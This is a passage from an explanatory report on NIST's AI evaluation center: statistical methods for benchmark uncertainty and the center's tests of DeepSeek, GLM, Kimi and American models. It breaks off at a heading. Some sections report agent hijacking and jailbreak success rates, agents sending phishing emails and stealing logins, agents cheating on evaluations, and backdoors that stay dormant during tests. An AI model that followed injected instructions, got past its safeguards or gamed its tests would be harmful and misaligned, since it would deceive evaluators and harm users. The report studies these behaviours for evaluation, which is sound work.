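For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 points, so the second model leads by 3 ± 3.4 points. Its lead could be due to chance even on these exact questions. With 20 tries per question, the margin would shrink to 2.4 points, and the evaluator could be fairly confident that the second model does better on this benchmark.

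For generalized accuracy, the same calculation gives a standard error of 3.9 points and a margin of 7.6. These figures are too large, because both models answered the same questions and an unusually easy set would raise both scores. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. If the models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.0 points and the margin to 5.9. A three-point lead is then one standard error, which is weak evidence that the second model is better at this kind of question.

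Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Under the same assumptions, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true three-point difference would require nearly 800 questions with 10 tries each. Miller's example, which uses different variances, requires 969 questions.

Many benchmarks are much smaller. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions. On it, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 95.5 with a standard error of 1.5, and GLM-5.2 a score of 91.4 with a standard error of 2.0. From these figures alone, the gap is 4.1 ± 4.9 points, so a reader can't rule out that the models are equally good at such questions. Comparing their answers question by question might well settle it, but outsiders can do that only if the evaluator publishes the result for each question.

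Ranking many models also increases the chance of finding false differences. If 22 models were equally good, testing all 231 possible pairs at the usual 5 percent significance level would still produce about 12 false differences on average. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant.

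The usual formula for an interval also works badly on small tests, because it assumes that average scores follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When a model gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. CAISI lists GPT-5.5's result on a mathematics benchmark of 30 questions as 100.0 ± 0.0, but 30 correct answers don't prove that the model would solve every similar question. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian one, which each take only a few lines of code. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89 to 100 percent.

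### What a mixed model adds

The calculations so far use only averages. AI 800-3 also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which has long been common in other fields but is rare in AI evaluation. A GLMM fits one equation to every answer from every AI model in the evaluation.

The equation is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds instead of percentages. A 0.9 chance of success means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. A simple version for a benchmark is:

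logit(p) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly. Each AI model has its own capability, θ, and each question its own difficulty, δ. The statistician treats difficulty as a random term, assuming that the questions' difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimating its width. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages p over that distribution instead of over the questions in the test.

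On this scale, the same improvement in capability changes the chance of success by different amounts on easy and hard questions. If θ rises by 1, a 0.9 chance of success becomes 0.96, while a 0.4 chance becomes 0.64. This is realistic because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve.

The random term also lets the evaluator use results from other questions when estimating how hard each one is. Suppose only two models have tried a question and both failed. A simple average would give it a success rate of zero. A mixed model would estimate that it is harder than average but not impossible, because few of the other questions are impossible. Luettgau and colleagues call this partial pooling, and recommend a Bayesian version of it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. Evaluations this small are common with agents, because a single task can cost hundreds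 of dollars to run.

The center has since used nearly the same equation to combine benchmarks. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it estimated a single capability for each of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks. It used the Rasch model, which researchers developed for human exams and which has the same θ − δ form. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes the Rasch model as exactly a GLMM when test-takers and questions both have random terms. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the tasks in one cybersecurity benchmark and used the equation to estimate its score on the whole set. A simple average would misestimate that score if the missing tasks were harder or easier than the rest.

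### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in many languages.

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation by √n made the intervals much too wide, because it includes uncertainty from selecting questions even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the shortcut was valid but imprecise. Averaging several tries per question gave narrower intervals, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether one model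 is better based on the same results.

Chemistry questions had higher estimated difficulty for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' own difficulty labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate level to expert level, were only weakly related to these estimates. NIST suggests that people and language models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a model that solves the "expert" questions has not necessarily passed the hardest part of the test.

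NIST also separated the variation within questions from the variation between them. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another than from one logic question to another.

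An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to a test like the tables task, but extra tries are more worthwhile for the logical arguments. Taking the majority answer from several tries may also improve a user's results on the arguments, but probably not on the tables.

According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a short outside summary, AI 800-3 suggests GLMMs mainly when a benchmark is not very large, or when an evaluator is testing many models or wants to study the difficulty of individual questions or the sources of variation. For testing one model on thousands of questions, Miller's formulas are probably enough.

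### When the assumptions fail

The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which NIST recommends that evaluators disclose. The fitted equation helps evaluators check some of these assumptions. For example, if a weak model solves many questions that should be very hard for it according to the equation, the evaluator should find out why.

The assumption of a bell curve is probably the least worrying. It is false in the worked example, where the questions have only two levels of difficulty. But McCulloch and Neuhaus (2012), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, found that the standard way of fitting these models is robust to assuming the wrong shape in many common situations.

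A more serious problem is that the simple equation gives each question the same difficulty for every AI model, although one model may be better at chemistry and another at physics. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model to allow for this. It places models and questions as if on a map, where the distance between a model and a question affects the chance of success. Without a term like this, an evaluator may be overconfident about which model is better. In the earlier comparison, the simple equation would in effect treat the second model's lead as the same on every question. The standard error of the lead would then be close to 1.7 points, instead of the correct 3.0 for a correlation of 0.5.

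An evaluator can also overstate the uncertainty in a comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) corrects an analysis from its own earlier draft, which had a random term for each category of question but none for each question. The analysis therefore lost most of the benefit of giving every model the same questions, and this changed the result of a comparison. According to the paper, the equation probably lacks a term for each question if the standard error of a difference is about as large as it would be for two unrelated sets of questions.

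Questions may also come in groups. Some reading tests have a dozen questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times the usual figure. A mixed-effects model can account for this grouping only if the evaluator includes a random term for each passage.

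For agents, scores also vary with the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted mixed models to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks and measured the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no noise. Rankings of combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models did well in one scaffold and badly in another.

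Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Evaluators had tried only two or three scaffolds on each of the nine benchmarks in one of the two collections, and more tasks can't show how a model would do in an untried one. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks was a better use of money when the aim was to rank models across varied work. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A buyer that already knows which scaffold it will use can ignore much of this and test the models in that scaffold.

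### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval accounts only for the sources of random variation included in its calculation. It doesn't account for leaked questions, which can even make a score look more certain. If 20 of the 40 harder questions in the worked example leak into the model's training data and the model then gets them right every time, its score rises from 70 to 82 percent, while the standard error for generalized accuracy falls from 2.7 to 2.4 points. The new interval runs from about 77 to 87 percent and excludes the model's true accuracy on unseen questions, which is still 70 percent.

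If a benchmark's questions have leaked, adding more tries would only make the evaluator more confident in an inflated score. Keeping the questions private may not fully prevent inflation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise a score. Cheating by agents inflates scores too if nobody reads the transcripts.

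Statistics can help find bad questions. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak models get right, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines three such methods, all of which assume that the questions measure a single ability. It also notes that a question with an unusual pattern of answers may be valid but test something different from the rest. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the question and decide whether it is flawed.

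Generalized accuracy also applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. The calculation treats the 100 questions as a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark authors usually write or collect questions in whatever way is practical, so that population can be hard to define. If the questions all come from American medical exams, even a narrow interval wouldn't show how well the model answers a parent in Kenya who leaves out half of a child's symptoms.

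## What has the center found when it tested models?

The center has published results on at least ten models since 2024. It tested the first two, both American, before their release. The others were Chinese open-weight models, most of which it could download and run on its own servers.

### American models before release

In autumn 2024, AISI and its UK counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They compared each model's capabilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development with those of models already on the market. Claude solved about a third of 40 public cybersecurity puzzles, roughly the same as the best comparison model. A month later, o1 solved 45 percent, while the best of its comparison models solved 35 percent.

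AISI also reported that its testers got past the built-in safeguards of Claude, an American product, in most cases. The company disclosed this weakness too. The two institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. Longer testing might have revealed more ability in either model.

In January 2025 AISI published its first study of agent hijacking, again using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in a public benchmark succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81 percent of the time, so relying on the public benchmark would have made the agent look safer than it was.

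AISI also repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time on some of the harmful tasks and succeeded within a few attempts on others. A company deciding what to let an agent do would want the success rate for each task, because an agent that never leaks a file but often sends a fraudulent email needs different restrictions from one that often leaks files but never sends fraudulent emails.

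### DeepSeek in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first report that September. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

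The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of presenting a request that gets past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because it gives both rates, while "12 times" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 96 percent against 8.

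To test for censorship, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for V3.1 as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The factor of four fits the Chinese answers better than the English ones, where the rate was about double. An American company that uses the model in English would see the problem in about one in 20 answers to such questions.

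NIST also found differences between languages in a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had since expanded its question set, so these figures can't show whether Kimi was more or less censored than V3.1.

NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its evidence was that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less on average for similar results. The comparison shows that a buyer could find a cheaper American alternative to V3.1. It doesn't support the broader claim, suggested by the plural in NIST's heading, that American models were generally cheaper.

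In an October 2025 essay, Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, attacked the report as politics presented as science. He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models. NIST's key findings include nothing about backdoors, although looking for them is among the center's tasks. That is weak evidence that the models have none, since a well-hidden backdoor would stay inactive during ordinary tests. Hartford's criticism applies better to how officials described the results. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, and a foreign model that resisted malicious instructions would be safer than an American one that followed them.

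NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, but this adoption figure also needs some care. DeepSeek released R1 that same month, so the comparison starts when the company was still little known. Downloads also don't measure use, because one person may download a model several times without running it, and a hosting company may download it once and serve a million people.

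### How the center measures a gap in months

By the time DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI had a new way to measure how far a Chinese model was behind American ones. It scores each model's overall capability with the Rasch equation and plots the models by release date. A model is on its country's frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from that country. The gap is how long before the new Chinese model an American model first reached the same level.

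CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 on the center's scale, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

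The individual scores look less one-sided:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
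| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, an American model about two months older, on four of the nine benchmarks. It trailed badly only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and the eight-month gap depends heavily on those three. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test, so it seems to count as much as the three mathematics tests together.

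The estimate could still be right. The mathematics tests are nearly saturated, so a fair estimate has to depend on harder ones. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, is also private, and outsiders have had only limited access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so V4 Pro is unlikely to have seen either in training. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have chosen the tests that made DeepSeek look worst.

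DeepSeek had used different benchmarks and, on CAISI's reading of its data, appeared to be only about two months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek might have picked flattering tests, or its model might have trained on material resembling them, and CAISI's figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. Changing the set of benchmarks moved the estimate by six months, far more than the margin CAISI gives for V4 Pro's capability. That margin is 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress if the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months.

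A single number is also a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular use. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 in mathematics but far worse as an agent rewriting old software.

CAISI's cost comparison favored DeepSeek's V4 Pro this time. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (a fragment of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

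The range is wide partly because the two companies charge differently for different kinds of text. At the prices CAISI used, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 10,000 costs about 21 cents with V4 Pro and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini if all the input is new. If the input is already in the provider's cache from an earlier step, the same work costs 3.6 cents with V4 Pro and 5.3 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Agents reread the same material many times, so V4 Pro may suit them better than its price for new input suggests.

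### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A month later, CAISI said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and equal in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

These figures don't necessarily mean that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap by two months since V4 Pro, because the benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment no longer include ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects. To measure a trend, the center would have to score both models on the same benchmarks.

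Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it much weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
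| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack on each. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. American models improved so much in April 2026 that a four-month lag meant a large gap in ability.

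The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar estimate with its own tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

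That range slightly overrates V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier when it came out. But UK AISI also thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it hadn't adapted its setup to them. The two government bodies used separate tests and still agreed quite closely on GLM-5.2, which is good evidence that the center's cyber estimate didn't just depend on its choice of benchmarks.

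The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, by contrast, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They may well be right about those tasks. Finding a flaw is a different skill from building an attack that uses it, and ExploitBench tests only the second. A company checking its own code could reasonably give more weight to Semgrep's result than to the center's.

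GLM-5.2 did better on security than CAISI's earlier results for DeepSeek suggested it would. CAISI chose the best of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. Automated red-teaming eventually succeeded, but GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than the other open models did, though not as long as the American closed models. CAISI ran the red-teaming test on only one malicious task, delivered in one way, so it is weak evidence about hijacking in general.

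GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a request was framed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so this result measures only willingness to help, and a model that gave confident but wrong answers would do just as badly.

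For an open-weight model, all these safeguard results are lower bounds on the risk, because someone with the weights can train the refusals away. A good score mainly measures how the model responds to people who haven't done that.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026 the center and UK AISI worked together again to test the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and outperformed GLM-5.2. According to UK AISI's summary of the joint result, the model trails the leading American models. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

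Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. For a defender, that is more worrying than the average, since an attacker who fails can usually try again. However, UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems. The two institutes called the assessment preliminary and used only a few benchmarks, all on cyber ability, so they did not measure Kimi K3's safeguards, censorship or general usefulness.

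Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, says the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from further training. It adds that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks.

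NIST lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.3 among the center's publications, and several others have tested the model too. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. The finding supports Z.ai's claim about exploitation and comes from a government that had no reason to favor the company. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* ranks the model eighth of 181 in its price class for general ability.

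The gap to American models again depends on the task. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding and verifying vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57.2 percent the center measured for Mythos Preview, a model from four months earlier, though Z.ai may have run the test differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months, using a combined index of cyber benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI.

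| Model | Tester | Ability | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

All these testers put Chinese open models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and that conclusion seems fairly reliable. Claims that the gap has shrunk or grown by a month or two from one model to the next are much less reliable, because the tests also changed.

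### Why are nearly all the reports about Chinese models?

Officially, the center publishes assessments of adversaries' systems because its mandate includes assessing them and the AI Action Plan directed it to publish the results. The mandate also covers the capabilities of American systems, but NIST's list of the center's publications includes no report devoted to an American model since the one on o1 in December 2024.

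There are practical reasons too. The center can download an open-weight model, test it and publish the results without the developer's permission. It usually studies unreleased American models under agreements with the companies, which have trade secrets to protect and security holes to fix. Open weights also make a public warning more urgent because a release can't be undone. As UK AISI points out, defenders therefore have only months to prepare before open models catch up. That argument would apply equally to American open-weight models. The center included one, gpt-oss, in its first DeepSeek report, but only for comparison.

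These comparisons do tell the public something about American models. The GLM-5.2 tables show, for example, that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on one cyber benchmark and lost to it on the other. Fuller results tend to come from the companies. CyberScoop relied on OpenAI's account when it reported that work with NIST had revealed two new vulnerabilities in an OpenAI product. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, but a company can also choose not to mention a test that went badly. Readers therefore see the worst results for Chinese models and only a selection of the results for American ones, which makes the American models look safer than they might if all the results were public.

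A subtler problem with the comparisons is that CAISI tested American models with their system-level safeguards in only some of its tests. In its capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without these safeguards, which are extra filters that companies put around a model. The filters would have made the models refuse some cyber tasks and score lower. In its security and safeguard tests, CAISI used American models with the filters on, while the Chinese models had none.

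Each choice has a reason, since testing without filters shows the most a model can do and testing with them shows what a customer will get. CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2 because someone who downloads it gets none. But together the choices present American models at their most capable in one chapter and their most cautious in the next, and the public cannot use a version that is both. A hacker choosing between GLM-5.2 and the public version of GPT-5.5 might find the Chinese model closer in practice than the ExploitBench scores suggest. A company that ran GLM-5.2 behind good filters of its own might also get a safer system than the one CAISI tested. Testing each model both ways, where developers allow it, would let readers distinguish the effects of the model from those of its filters.

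CAISI also took steps to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to make sure it had set up the model correctly.

### Do the reports follow the center's own guidelines?

The GLM-5.2 report follows the advice on settings in AI 800-2 well. It gives the token budget for most agent tasks, names the software that ran the agents, and states which compressed version of the model CAISI used and why. It also warns that Z.ai's own service might behave differently. Another laboratory with the same hardware could repeat most of the public benchmarks, but outsiders have to trust the center's results on PortBench and the hijacking test because both are private.

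The treatment of uncertainty is more mixed. The V4 Pro report gives a margin of error for each model's overall capability, but none for the individual benchmark scores or for the eight-month figure, which readers are most likely to repeat. The GLM-5.2 report gives a standard error for every score but doesn't state whether it is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, although AI 800-3 calls for this. Readers can work it out in some cases. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 got 91.4 percent of 198 questions right. The simple formula for the standard error of generalized accuracy, √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198), gives 2.0 percentage points, which matches the error in the report.

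The report is not cautious enough about its small tests. It used only 30 malicious cyber requests. If a model complied with three of them, the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be about 3 to 26 percent. Other language models graded the answers, and the report includes no figures on how often people agreed with the grades. The International Network's guide, which the center helped to write as a member, recommends measuring that agreement.

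In the hijacking test, CAISI followed its usual practice of picking the strongest attack for each model on one set of examples and measuring that attack's success on another. This kept it from inflating the result by choosing the attack that happened to do best on the final test.

AI 800-2 also advises evaluators not to make claims beyond what they tested. The first DeepSeek announcement did not follow this advice in its general heading about cost or in Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI. The 2026 reports are more careful. They qualify their main judgments about GLM-5.2 with "probably," and the V4 Pro report states in a heading that DeepSeek's model costs less than others of similar ability.

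The easiest improvement would be to publish the result for each question on the public benchmarks. Outsiders could then recalculate the eight-month gap without ARC-AGI-2 or with different weights, and see how much of it depends on the center's choices.

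## How do companies and other outside partners take part?

To test an unreleased American model, the center needs the developer's cooperation. It also relies on outsiders for expertise, data and sometimes the tests themselves. In March 2026 NIST told its advisory committee about three kinds of agreement that the center uses:

| Agreement | Partners | What they provide | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
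| Memorandum of understanding | Large AI developers | Models before and after release, and permission to attack them | Confidential results and security advice |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Companies, nonprofits, universities | Expertise, software, data or money | NIST's expertise, and the first option to license inventions |
| Data transfer agreement | Organizations with private benchmarks, data or AI applications | Material for NIST to study | In some cases, a benchmark that the center has improved |

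Companies and other outside partners take part through research arrangements. In the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, for example, NIST agrees not to use its ARIA program to test the submitted systems for oversight or certification.

### Testing agreements with developers

AISI made its first two testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set out how AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. In return, AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

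In May 2026, a month before President Trump's order on early government access to new models, CAISI signed agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also announced that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Those partnerships were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026), which cites Politico.

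Developers often give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards, or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. The companies also waive their terms of service so the center can try jailbreaks and look for security holes. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings, which should let officials ask about threats they couldn't describe on an ordinary network.

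The developer gets expert criticism of its product in private. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two weaknesses that it first thought were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it worked out how to exploit them. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

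Testers can also get much deeper access than any customer has. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, models without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and some of the failures would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into continuing access at various stages of a model's development.

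Microsoft's agreement is also about methods. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it will work with NIST on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. It argues that no company can test for national security risks alone.

Outsiders know much less about the terms. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* points out that when CAISI announced the 2026 agreements, the administration did not disclose their details or any controls it might impose after a bad result. NIST's announcements do not specify how long before release the center gets a model, whether a company may hold one back, or what happens if the center finds a serious danger and the company still wants to release the model. NIST's *Agreement Authorities* describes a memorandum of understanding as non-binding, although that description concerns research with state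 agencies and public universities. If the companies' memoranda work the same way, a developer could probably withdraw at any time.

The center also keeps most of its results private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because companies need time to fix security holes, but secrecy about the purpose of the tests is harder to justify. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, thinks the center needs to publish what it is testing for. It could do that without revealing any questions, for example by saying that it tests whether a model helps people without laboratory training make a known chemical weapon.

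### The TRAINS taskforce

Other agencies take part in the center's tests through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which AISI set up in November 2024 and the center still chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members included the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Energy Department's included ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

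Members develop tests together, run joint red-teaming exercises and give feedback on evaluations. Their work covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They can also check answers that the center's computer scientists may not be able to judge, such as those about nuclear material.

Under this arrangement, several agencies may also learn about weaknesses in a developer's model. According to NIST, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions. Most of those uses are probably defensive, but the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it could have a reason to want a weakness in a widely used model to stay unfixed. The taskforce would be easier to trust if a published rule required the center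 to always tell the developer about any weakness found.

### How a CRADA works

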